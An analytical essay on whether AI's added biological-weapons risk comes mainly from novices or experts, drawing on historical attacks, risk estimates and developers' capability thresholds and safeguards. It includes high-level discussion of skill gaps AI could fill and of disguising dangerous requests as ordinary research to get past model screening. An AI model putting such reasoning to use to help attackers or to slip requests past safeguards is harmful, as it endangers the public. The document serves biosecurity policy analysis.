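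The table raises skill tenfold but intent 33-fold, so it does not show that intent is the more powerful factor. Nor does it show that greater skill would cause such a rise in intent. Righetti considers some response plausible, but his main scenario only doubles the attempt rate for non-experts. That may be too cautious, because he also assumes that AI coaching brings graduates' laboratory success to more than half of what PhDs achieve without it. If PhDs' tenfold higher attempt rate comes mainly from their better chances of success, graduates' attempts should more than double. Doubling could be about right, or even too high, if the difference comes mainly from awareness or access.

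There is some evidence that feasibility affects intent. Righetti cites research in which people attributed the lack of attacks with contagious agents to the difficulty of such attacks, and mentions that al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges that AI-assisted planning will probably increase both attempts and successes, and cites documented plots in which attackers used AI. But it counts growth in the number of capable people as part of the attempt rate, so this judgement is only partly about motive. Its probabilities also cover only the direction of a change, not its size. For skills that spread from war zones, it expects more successes but probably not more attempts, so it does not treat greater skill as a general cause of intent.

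Violence also changes for reasons unrelated to feasibility. Amodei observes that serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the shift. Killers seem to have copied one another. Righetti reports that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, which he links to geopolitical events. Covid-19 showed how much harm a virus can do, but it does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda focus more on biological weapons. Lone actors may react differently.

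Biology PhDs already have the skills and almost never attack, but there are too few of them for their record to be much evidence against a strong response. At Righetti's rate, and assuming that past conditions were like today's, the expected number of virus releases by PhDs over 30 years is 0.18, so the most likely outcome is none. Even at the top of his range, 3 attempts per million, the chance of no release would be 16%. The record does count against the median expert answer in the survey, about 10 per million, which implies six releases in that time.

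If killers mainly imitate one another, few people might try this method for years after AI makes it practical. Then one well-publicised attack could lead others to copy it. A few quiet years after models become capable enough would therefore be weak evidence that the intent rate will stay low.

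## The objection that experts cause the worst attacks

Most of the people behind the best-known chemical and biological attacks were not novices. Some had advanced scientific training, and states ran the largest weapons programmes. If experts have done the most damage so far, it seems odd to set the first threshold for novices.

### The historical cases

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. When the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it said that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so no court tested the evidence against him. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. It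 was also impossible to tell from the material what skills the attacker had needed, so this standard example of an expert attack does not show that expertise was necessary. The attack did fairly little damage partly because the letters were sent to few people and anthrax does not spread from person to person the way flu does.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had far more people and money. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology and that another senior member was a medical doctor. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, roughly twice the estimated cost of South Africa's state biological programme. In the early 1990s, members repeatedly released what they hoped were biological weapons, with no known human casualties. Bleek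 thinks the cult probably never had an organism that could hurt anyone, and that even with one, several other obstacles would have stopped it.

The cult's chemical weapons did kill people. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) describes three attacks with a nerve agent within about a year. In the first, the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. The second killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994, and the third killed 13 and injured more than 5,500 on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. A crude method of release helped keep the Tokyo death toll down.

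The members of the Rajneeshee religious movement who carried out the 1984 poisonings in Oregon had less training. They contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants, hoping to keep local voters at home on election day. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died, because the group had chosen something that rarely kills healthy adults. A nurse led the effort, but the group's commune had what investigators, quoted in *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, called a "fairly sophisticated medical research laboratory".

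States have had much larger budgets. Righetti cites estimates of $700 million for the American biological weapons programme and $35 billion for the Soviet one. Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, and an accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 Soviet citizens. States also carried out the worst chemical attacks. Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed thousands. Biological programmes have done much less harm than their budgets might suggest, mainly because governments rarely used what they built, but the programmes also had technical problems. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) describes how secrecy made it hard for the large Soviet and Iraqi teams to share knowledge, and how Iraq failed at one production step although it had the right equipment.

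### A record made when few people could succeed

These cases come from a world in which very few people could make a biological weapon. If novices have no chance of success, every successful attacker will be an expert no matter how often novices try, because N × r × s is zero whenever s is zero. The list of successful attackers therefore doesn't show how many novices would attempt an attack if AI gave them a real chance of success.

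Righetti's estimate shows the same effect with less extreme numbers. PhDs account for 74% of the expected virus releases at baseline but 21% with AI coaching. Someone who studied attacks from the baseline period would rightly conclude that experts were the main danger, but that conclusion would be wrong once attackers had AI coaching.

This selection effect removes a reason to ignore novices, but it is not evidence that they would attack. The effect is also weaker for chemical weapons, because more people can already make them.

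The biological record is also tiny. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and release an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters. Even if half of all such attempts came from people without advanced training, there would be a one-in-four chance that the first two both came from people with advanced training. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters, so one different attacker could have reversed the pattern.

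### What databases of plots show

Failed plots and attacks that need little skill are more informative, because non-experts can appear among them. In *Foundational Datasets*, Binder (2025) summarises several databases kept by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. He finds that violent non-state actors who pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological plots are extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. These findings suggest that many unskilled people are interested in such weapons, but that very few of them have made progress towards a sophisticated biological attack.

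The data on education are poor. One database covers 541 people between 1932 and 2024, but public sources gave the education of only 148. Of those, 54 had some postgraduate education, 51 had some undergraduate education and 43 had none beyond school. The postgraduate share of 36% is far higher than in the general population, but news reports may be more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than the lack of one. Depending on the education of the other 393 people, the true share could be from 10% to 83%.

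Twelve individuals in the database each killed at least five people, 203 in total. Only one was known to have an advanced education, and Binder judges that the other 11 probably lacked one. The argument from numbers predicts roughly this for methods that need little skill, because most people who can use them are not experts. However, all 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and they killed an average of 17 people each. In START's separate database of criminal cases, some of the worst casualties resulted from ignorance or indifference, not a plan to kill many people. The 12 cases are therefore only weak evidence about who would try to start an epidemic.

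Education may not have much influence on the choice of weapon either. Maryland Today, a University of Maryland news site, reports on a study in which Thomas Guarrieri and Collin Meisel compared extremists who had pursued chemical or biological weapons with other violent extremists. They found no evidence that education affected whether someone pursued these weapons. The study was exploratory, and it included only people who were already extremists, so it cannot show whether educated people are less likely to become extremists. But it is slight evidence against Righetti's assumption that PhDs are ten times as likely as graduates to attempt an attack.

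Some people who give up on these weapons remain dangerous. Binder reports 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and in at least 12 of these they went on to plan a conventional attack. AI might have kept some of these plotters working on the original weapon, but that depends on why they gave it up, which we can't tell from the totals.

### Trained groups and insiders

Aum had a trained leader, a large budget and several years, but its biological weapons still failed, which is a problem for both sides of the argument. The failure is evidence against treating a degree as a measure of danger. It is also unsurprising on Righetti's figures, since a single PhD who tries has only about a 13% chance of making a virus and getting past the operational obstacles.

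But AI could help a group that would otherwise fail. Aum's lead biologist had trained with viruses but was trying to work with bacteria, and specialists working outside their specialty may gain the most from current models. Sandbrink argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could already supply a piece of knowledge that the cult seems to have lacked, and that an AI laboratory assistant might have helped with some of its experiments. He describes a similar gap at al-Qaeda, whose lead anthrax scientist was a food microbiologist who learned about such weapons as he went along.

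Aum was also unusually persistent. Most lone attackers would probably give up within months, but the cult returned to biological weapons several times over about three years and remained committed to violence despite repeated failure. A group like that would have had much longer to benefit from an AI adviser. But Bleek blames the failure as much on the cult's bungling as on the difficulty of the task. Its leader changed direction on a whim, and members did not pay enough attention to technical problems. An AI adviser would have helped the cult less if it had not followed the advice.

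Insiders who work with dangerous organisms already have the skills, a laboratory and an ordinary reason to be there. A chatbot cannot give a novice those things, but it also adds little for an insider who already has them. Insiders may therefore contribute a great deal to baseline risk and much less to marginal risk. The exception is an insider who lacks one skill that a model could supply, such as planning a release.

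### A few very large attacks

The objection is stronger when it concerns severity rather than past success. Deaths in epidemics are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total. Suppose 990 attacks kill 10 people each, nine kill 1,000 each and one kills a million. The largest attack then accounts for 98% of the deaths. If only an expert could have carried it out, the number of possible attackers would be a very bad guide to expected harm.

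Most injuries from past attacks came from one attack. Binder's data for 1990 to 2024 include 284 attacks or attempted attacks, with at least 5,845 injuries. By Zanders' figures, the Tokyo attack would account for about 94% of those injuries. Deaths are much less concentrated, with Tokyo's 13 making up about 2% of the 546 recorded, partly because insurgents carried out many of the other attacks.

Epidemics could have a far longer tail. Righetti compared several distributions of the number of people an epidemic might kill, based on past epidemics and on forecasts. Most averaged between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the expected deaths may therefore come from these very rare epidemics.

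In Righetti's scenario, experts match novices if their attacks are seven times as severe on average, and they could reach that average without causing such events often. Suppose an ordinary epidemic kills 2.5 million people, but one in ten of those caused by experts kills 150 million. Epidemics caused by experts would then kill about 17 million people on average, about seven times the ordinary toll. One in a hundred would be enough if those epidemics killed 1.5 billion people each.

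Experts might also start epidemics more often. Righetti gave every group the same 20% chance, though his typical reviewer disagreed. He based the 20% on three rough guesses: a 40% chance that any known virus would be suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. Expertise could improve only the last two, so even a perfect expert would be at most 2.5 times as likely as Righetti's average attacker to start an epidemic with a known virus. Unless novices do much worse than that average, most of the sevenfold difference would have to come from deadlier epidemics.

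It is not clear that experts can reliably cause deadlier attacks. The death toll also depends on immunity, medicine and the public response, which no attacker fully controls. Righetti notes that forecasters, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely than the history of natural epidemics would suggest. He suggests that this may be because such a virus is very hard to design. If so, few experts can currently cause an epidemic that deadly, and the question is whether AI will help them do so.

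The worst chemical attacks would probably do less harm than the worst biological ones. Sandbrink points out that chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, which limits how much AI could increase their harm. A larger chemical attack mostly requires more material and better delivery, so money and organisation may matter more than unusual scientific ability.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

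Sandbrink distinguishes two ways in which AI could make biological weapons more dangerous. It could help more people do what experts can already do, or it could make the worst possible attack worse. He expected large language models to do mainly the first. He expected biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, to do mainly the second, and to help sophisticated groups most. He thought language models would make individuals, groups and states more capable, rather than helping only novices, but would not make the worst possible attack much worse.

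The argument from numbers is about wider access. It treats d, the severity of a successful attack, as fixed for each group. If AI also changes severity, the harm it adds through a group becomes

N × r × (Δs × d + s′ × Δd),

where s′ is the success rate with AI and Δd is the rise in severity. The new term, s′ × Δd, is larger for people who are likely to succeed. In Righetti's coaching scenario, s′ is about 27% for PhDs, 3% for graduates and 0.3% for others. For each person who tries, the same increase in severity therefore adds about nine times as much harm through a PhD as through a graduate.

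In Righetti's second scenario, AI provides the coaching described earlier and also helps a team of experts design a virus that most judges on a panel consider comparable to Covid-19. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, so a count of potential attackers would not show the added risk. Righetti estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but that expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

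The reviewers' answers show the same pattern. The median expert kept the number of capable people at 350,000 and raised the annual risk of an epidemic only from 0.6% to 0.8%, but raised expected deaths from 7,000 to 68,000 a year.

Righetti's figures are again medians, so they probably understate the change in expected harm. He raised the top of his range for deaths in an epidemic from 10 million to 100 million and left the bottom at 100,000. If both ranges are lognormal, the median rises about threefold, from 1 million to 3.2 million, but the average rises almost elevenfold, from 2.7 million to 29 million. Righetti's own central figure rises fourfold, from 2.5 million to 10 million.

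He assigns the more dangerous virus to all three groups, although his test is whether a team of experts could design one. The table shows how much this choice matters. It uses his central figures, which give higher totals than his published medians.

| Who can use the more dangerous virus | Deaths added per year through PhDs | Deaths added per year through non-experts | PhDs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
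| Nobody (coaching only) | 3,000 | 21,000 | 12% |
| PhDs only | 33,000 | 21,000 | 61% |
| Everyone | 33,000 | 133,000 | 20% |

If only PhDs can use the discovery, they account for most of the added harm, and the argument from numbers fails. If everyone can use it, non-experts again account for most of the added harm, and the total is about three times as high. A higher ceiling is therefore a reason to focus on experts, but only while they alone can use the discovery.

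There are reasons to think they would for a while. Many of the people Righetti interviewed doubted that an individual, especially a novice, could discover such a virus, since professional research groups struggle to do so. But someone who cannot make the discovery may still be able to use one that another person has published. Sandbrink worries most about the two kinds of AI being combined, with design tools making worse attacks possible and language models enabling many more people to carry them out.

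That combination looks more realistic now than it did in 2023. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, increasingly run some biological design work themselves. This lets a wider range of people use specialised tools. It also lets experts test and improve many more designs, so a sophisticated group could progress much faster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) likewise warns that agents combined with these tools may make biological capabilities more accessible, easier to scale up or more sophisticated. Neither brief establishes which effect is larger. Sandbrink's distinction is still useful for describing risks, but it no longer neatly separates two kinds of product.

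### Whether experts or states deserve priority

People who want more attention on experts can point out that the attackers who came closest to mass casualties often had some training but lacked something specific, and AI is good at filling such gaps. An expert's attack could be much worse, and the newest tools may raise the maximum harm it could cause. Some also argue that experts will benefit from each new model first.

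The main reply, based on the number of possible attackers, is a good one as long as severity does not differ much between groups. Righetti's reason for leaving out organised groups provides a second reply. Several sources suggest that moderately resourced groups and individual experts can plausibly make a dangerous virus already, which leaves AI less room to help them. But "plausibly" covers a wide range of success rates. His own laboratory success rate for PhDs is only 20%, and Aum, a moderately resourced group, failed completely. This second reply is much weaker for an attacker who would succeed 13% of the time without AI than for one who would succeed 90% of the time.

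Few actors are states, but they could do the most damage. A government can hire the experts that a novice would need AI to replace, so AI probably improves its chance of success less. AI might instead affect whether a government wants such weapons. Sandbrink suggests that design tools could make biological weapons more predictable and better targeted, and so more attractive to states that currently see little military use for them. That would raise a state's intent rate as well as its ability, and a new programme could also cause accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk.

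Nobody seems to have estimated how much harm AI adds through states. In the coaching scenario, non-experts add about 21,000 expected deaths a year. AI would add as many through states if it raised the annual chance of a state-caused epidemic that killed 100 million people by about one in 5,000. The available evidence can't show whether AI causes an increase that small.

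## Whether the first threshold should sit at novices

The first threshold determines when a developer starts restricting a model. The argument from numbers depends on the assumption that this threshold belongs where marginal risk is greatest. Even if AI adds most of its expected harm through novices, they may not be the first group a model makes dangerous, or the group that safeguards affect most.

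Karnofsky offers a better rule in principle, which is that the expected damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delays to beneficial uses and restrictions on them. To apply it, a developer has to know when harm from each group of possible attackers begins and how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent.

### Help that reaches experts first

Some critics argue that models cross a novice threshold too late. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may get useful help from a model long before it can guide a beginner. A developer that waits for studies to show novices succeeding could release several models that are already dangerous when experts use them.

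Suppose an attack has ten steps, and successive models master them one at a time in a random order. An expert already knows nine steps, a person with some training knows seven, and a novice knows none. The missing steps vary from person to person. The table shows the share of each group that could complete all ten with a model's help.

| Steps the model has mastered | Experts, who lack one | People with some training, who lack three | Novices, who lack all ten |
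|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 47% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Novices learn a lot from the earlier models but still can't complete every step. In practice, a person can be partly able to do a step, and some steps need practical skill that a model can't supply, but people who start with more of the needed knowledge and skill will usually succeed with earlier models than novices will. This fits what OpenAI said in April 2025, which was that its o3 and o4-mini models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that its systems were close to giving novices meaningful help.

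One reply is that the early harm is small because there are few experts. In Righetti's scenario, AI coaching adds 6.0 virus releases per 1,000 years through PhDs and 42.6 through everyone else. Helping only PhDs for about seven years would therefore add as much expected harm as helping everyone else for one year.

That is a good reason to worry more about novices, but not to ignore experts. Righetti's central figures imply 6.0 releases per 1,000 years, or about 3,000 expected deaths a year. At the value per life he used, the damage would be roughly $25 billion a year, which could justify expensive safeguards. If the intent rate were 30 times lower, as he suggests in his appendix, the damage would be under $1 billion a year, and broad restrictions might cost more than they saved. Whether to act at all therefore depends heavily on the intent rate.

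The other reply is that developers can act before a model has clearly crossed the threshold. Anthropic did so as a precaution with Claude Opus 4, and the Active Site trial later found no clear gain for novices who had access to that model.

Written tests make early action more likely because it is hard to rule out danger from a model with high scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests, models went from mostly below the expert level in early 2023 to well above it. Developers can also use evidence about experts when judging the novice threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's thresholds, says that Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed the lowest tier, and cites information that could save even experts substantial time.

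Precaution shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Some models Anthropic released before Opus 4 may already have helped experts. Another developer could also read the same threshold less cautiously and wait for a laboratory trial.

Developers could get more warning by watching the trend in biological test scores. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that these scores have risen steadily over generations of models. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but only because their safeguards make them refuse risky tasks. A developer could choose a score at which it starts preparing safeguards, if it tests the model with those refusals turned off.

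### People with partial training

Laboratory technicians, master's students and scientists who have moved into biology from another field know much more than novices and greatly outnumber experts. Suppose that for every expert, who lacks one of the ten steps, there are ten such people, who each lack three. Once a model can handle five steps, an average of 0.8 of those ten people can succeed, compared with 0.5 experts. People with some training then already outnumber experts among those able to carry out an attack, while novices still have no chance.

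Righetti's estimate includes most of these people among the 20 million STEM graduates, whose average laboratory success rate is 1%. Success rates may vary widely within that group. Suppose that 2 million of the graduates have some laboratory training and an 8% chance of success, while the other 18 million have a chance of about 0.2%. If a model raised the trained graduates' chance to 20% and did nothing for the rest, the average for all 20 million would rise by only 1.2 percentage points.

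At Righetti's intent rate for graduates (0.03 per million a year), this gain would add 1.9 releases per 1,000 years. But people with some training may be more aware of the method and more confident that it would work. At a rate of 0.1 per million, between his rates for graduates and PhDs, the gain would add 6.2, slightly more than AI coaching adds through PhDs.

A trial of near-beginners, such as Active Site's, would miss this, because in this example its participants would have gained nothing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some thresholds distinguish between people with no scientific background, those with a general STEM background and those with an advanced biology degree. These categories are based on education and leave out a technician's practical experience.

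The wording of the lowest tiers already allows a better test. A biology graduate with two years' experience as a technician arguably still fits the "basic" technical background that Anthropic and OpenAI refer to. Testing such people would trigger the novice threshold much earlier, which would answer much of the timing objection.

### Reasons that do not depend on numbers

Developers might set the first threshold at novices because novices are easier to study than experts, because safeguards stop them more easily, or because restrictions aimed at experts do more damage to research.

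Karnofsky's proposals suggest that expert uplift is testable, at least in principle, though novices are easier to recruit and compare. He recommends describing "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could in principle run and use for key decisions, and then designing cheaper, more practical tests around them. For the novice threshold, determined people without deep expertise would use the model to attempt a safe task about as difficult as making a weapon, and a control group would attempt it without the model. For state programmes, people with some expertise would attempt safe work that normally takes top specialists. He cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

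Ease of testing is therefore a practical advantage, but it can't settle which group the first threshold should cover. A trial with novices gives poor early warning if they fail until a model can do nearly everything.

The claim about safeguards is more convincing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Novices are less able to do that, and they need more help. Suppose each dangerous request has a 50% chance of getting past screening, independently of the others. Someone who needs two answers has a 25% chance of getting both, while someone who needs 20 has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all.

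The real difference is probably much smaller, because people can try again and a weakness in the screening may let many requests through. Novices can also learn about a weakness from someone more skilled. Still, safeguards probably prevent a larger share of the harm from novices than from experts. If, in Righetti's scenario, they prevented 90% of the releases that coaching adds among non-experts and 50% of those it adds among PhDs, they would prevent about 38 releases by non-experts and 3 by PhDs per 1,000 years.

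The argument from the number of possible attackers helps explain why safeguards must be ready by the time novices can succeed, but it doesn't justify waiting until then. The same screening applies to everyone, so turning it on earlier would prevent some harm from experts.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 shows that safeguards can hinder research. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from researchers. In August, Anthropic updated the screening, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests, mostly for everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development,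 because it continued to block requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

That month Anthropic also published *Claude accelerates protein design*, a post on results obtained with its Mythos and Opus models. In it, Anthropic said that life science research tasks were blocked in its most capable model. This meant that scientists elsewhere were missing out on useful help with their research.

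However, Anthropic imposed these restrictions even though it judged that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same technology, couldn't replace most forms of world-class expertise. A high expert threshold therefore did not protect researchers, and the effect on them depended on how broad the screening was. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards for Opus 4 targeted a narrow set of weapons-related tasks, whereas Anthropic mentioned skilled actors and state weapons programmes when it explained Fable 5's broader safeguards. Screening designed to stop experts has to cover more ordinary research, which is a good reason to delay broad restrictions but not narrow ones.

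### The upper tiers in force

Anthropic's upper tier covers novel chemical and biological weapons. Its wording used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that since May 2026 a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it looks like a stricter requirement. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could materially improve expert teams' chances but could not replace most top specialists, so it might well have met the older description.

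In September 2026, MCNAIR agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed this tier. But it criticised the company for apparently not asking any outside group to check that judgement before release, although outsiders had reviewed the model for other risks. It also found no new automated test for this tier since May.

Reaching the upper tier might not change much by itself. According to GovAI, the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promises regardless of what its competitors do are the minimum for both tiers, although Anthropic could choose to do more.

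OpenAI's upper tier, Critical, covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. It also covers systems that could complete the process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI is rewriting the framework that contains this wording. Google's April 2026 framework has no separate tier for experts or states.

Karnofsky proposed a tier for states. A model would reach it if it enabled several moderately resourced state programmes to match what a well-resourced team of top experts could do in 2023. He thought the safeguards might have to stop governments from stealing the model or getting around its restrictions, which is much harder than stopping an individual.

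Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a tier for novices making known weapons and a tier for experts making novel ones, but none for experts making known weapons. AI is most likely to help this last group first, so the upper tiers don't resolve the timing objection. In 2025, Microsoft's framework did cover such help, at its Medium level.

### One model under four designs

Suppose a model raises PhDs' laboratory success rate from 20% to 60%, graduates' from 1% to 1.5% and other people's from 0.1% to 0.15%. With Righetti's other baseline figures, it would add 12.1 releases per 1,000 years through PhDs and 1.0 through everyone else. The table shows how four threshold designs would treat the model, first if it helps only with known weapons and then if it also lets experts develop highly dangerous novel ones.

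| Design | Known weapons only | Novel weapons too |
|---|---|---|
| Novice tier, then a higher tier for experts and novel weapons (OpenAI, 2025) | No tier crossed | Higher tier crossed |
| High level for either novices or experts with novel weapons (OpenAI, 2023) | Not crossed | Crossed |
| First tier for experts with known weapons (Microsoft, 2025) | Crossed | Crossed |
| Limit of 10 added releases per 1,000 years | Crossed | Crossed |

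The first row assumes that the developer does not count a half-point gain for graduates as significant. A cautious developer might turn on its safeguards anyway if it could not rule out a larger gain.

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model "High" if it could enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that enabled someone with basic training to create a known or novel one. The 2025 version kept the novice criterion at High and moved the expert criterion to Critical. The older High level is better at catching a model that helps experts with novel weapons before it helps novices, but it still misses one that helps experts only with known weapons. The 2023 framework put that case at a lower level, Medium, where OpenAI placed its o1 model. The older High level also gave two quite different dangers the same label, although stopping a state programme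 could take much stronger safeguards than stopping a student.

Microsoft's design covers both versions, but models that are only slightly useful to experts could trigger it. Its phrase "some assistance" might apply to a good search engine. If the first tier required burdensome safeguards, researchers would face restrictions on models that added very little risk.

A limit on total added harm removes the need to choose a group. On Righetti's figures, a limit of 10 added releases per 1,000 years would allow an extra 0.2% chance of an epidemic each year. Help to PhDs alone would reach that limit if it raised their laboratory success rate by 33 percentage points. For graduates alone, the figure is 6.4 points, and for others alone, it is 1.9 points.

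If a model helps several groups, a developer can divide each group's gain by the gain that would reach the limit by itself, then add the results. A total above 1 exceeds the limit. For the invented model, the total is 40/33 + 0.5/6.4 + 0.05/1.9, or about 1.3.

These figures depend on how severe experts' attacks would be and on intent rates, and nobody knows either. If experts' attacks were seven times as severe, a gain of about 5 points for PhDs would do as much harm as a 33-point gain did before. If everyone's intent rate were 30 times lower, even a model that enabled every PhD and every graduate to make a virus would fall short of the limit.

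The calculation is still useful for setting capability thresholds. No framework defines a "significant" gain, and the definition should differ between groups. Righetti's figures suggest that a gain of a few points for graduates matters about as much as a gain of 30 points for PhDs, unless attacks by PhDs are much more harmful. A developer could publish the gain it considers significant for each group, along with its assumptions, so that outsiders can challenge them.

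### One model in two forms

Anthropic has also begun to give different people different access to the same model. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

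According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an older model, Opus 5, usually answers the biology questions that Fable 5.2's safeguards flag. Verified scientists get looser safeguards. Access is considerably wider than in June, when Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 would go to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

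A virologist without verification gets the same restricted model as a novice, so the arrangement doesn't treat experts in general as safe. It does assume that scientists at vetted organisations will rarely misuse the model, or that their employers or Anthropic will notice if they do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, as it does for Fable.

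The number of potential attackers supports this approach. Suppose the programme admitted 10,000 PhD biologists who were as likely to attempt an attack as the PhDs in Righetti's estimate, and the model helped them as much as the AI coaching in that estimate would. The programme would add about 0.4 releases per 1,000 years, compared with 48.7 if everyone had the same help. Vetting and monitoring might reduce the 0.4.

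But a vetted scientist's attack could be much worse. It would have to do about 120 times as much damage as an average attack for the two totals to match, which is unlikely with known weapons but conceivable with novel ones. Vetting also can't exclude every dangerous person. The scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would presumably have looked like an ideal applicant. Someone could steal a verified user's account or set up a company to gain access.

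This makes Anthropic's judgement about the upper tier very important. If Mythos 5.2 can't replace top specialists, giving it to vetted biologists adds little risk and could greatly help research. If that judgement is wrong, Anthropic is giving the most dangerous help to the people best able to use it.

Verified access also weakens the case for waiting to restrict everyone else. If most biologists could keep working with a less restricted model, a developer could introduce broad safeguards earlier with less disruption to research. The safeguards would then mainly hinder people who struggle to get verified, such as independent researchers or small laboratories.

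### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Users can then remove the safeguards or train the models further on biology, and the developers can't monitor users or withdraw the models.

This makes the number of novices matter more. In the earlier example, safeguards prevented 90% of the harm added through non-experts and 50% of the harm added through PhDs. That left about 7 added releases per 1,000 years, of which PhDs accounted for about 40%. Without safeguards, all 48.7 added releases remain, and PhDs account for only 12% of them. Experts therefore make up a larger share of the added risk from a well-guarded closed model than from an open one.

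At first, open weights may mostly help people with the technical skill to run and modify a large model. But one skilled person can share a modified version with everyone else, or build a tool that makes the model easier to use, so it could help novices a year after its release.

The timing objection is therefore more serious for open models. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards if new evidence shows that it underestimated the risk. The developer of an open model has its last chance to act when it decides whether to publish, so its testing has to allow for improvements that other people make later. If experts already find the model very useful, it is little reassurance that the model has not yet crossed a novice threshold. The developer also can't reserve special access for vetted scientists, because anyone can download the weights.

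Open models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The best open models usually lag behind the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model may only delay the spread of its abilities. If an open model caught up after a year, the safeguards in the example would have prevented about 0.04 expected releases, or roughly a 0.8% chance of an epidemic. That could still be worth a lot, particularly if governments used the year to improve other defences, such as screening synthetic DNA orders.
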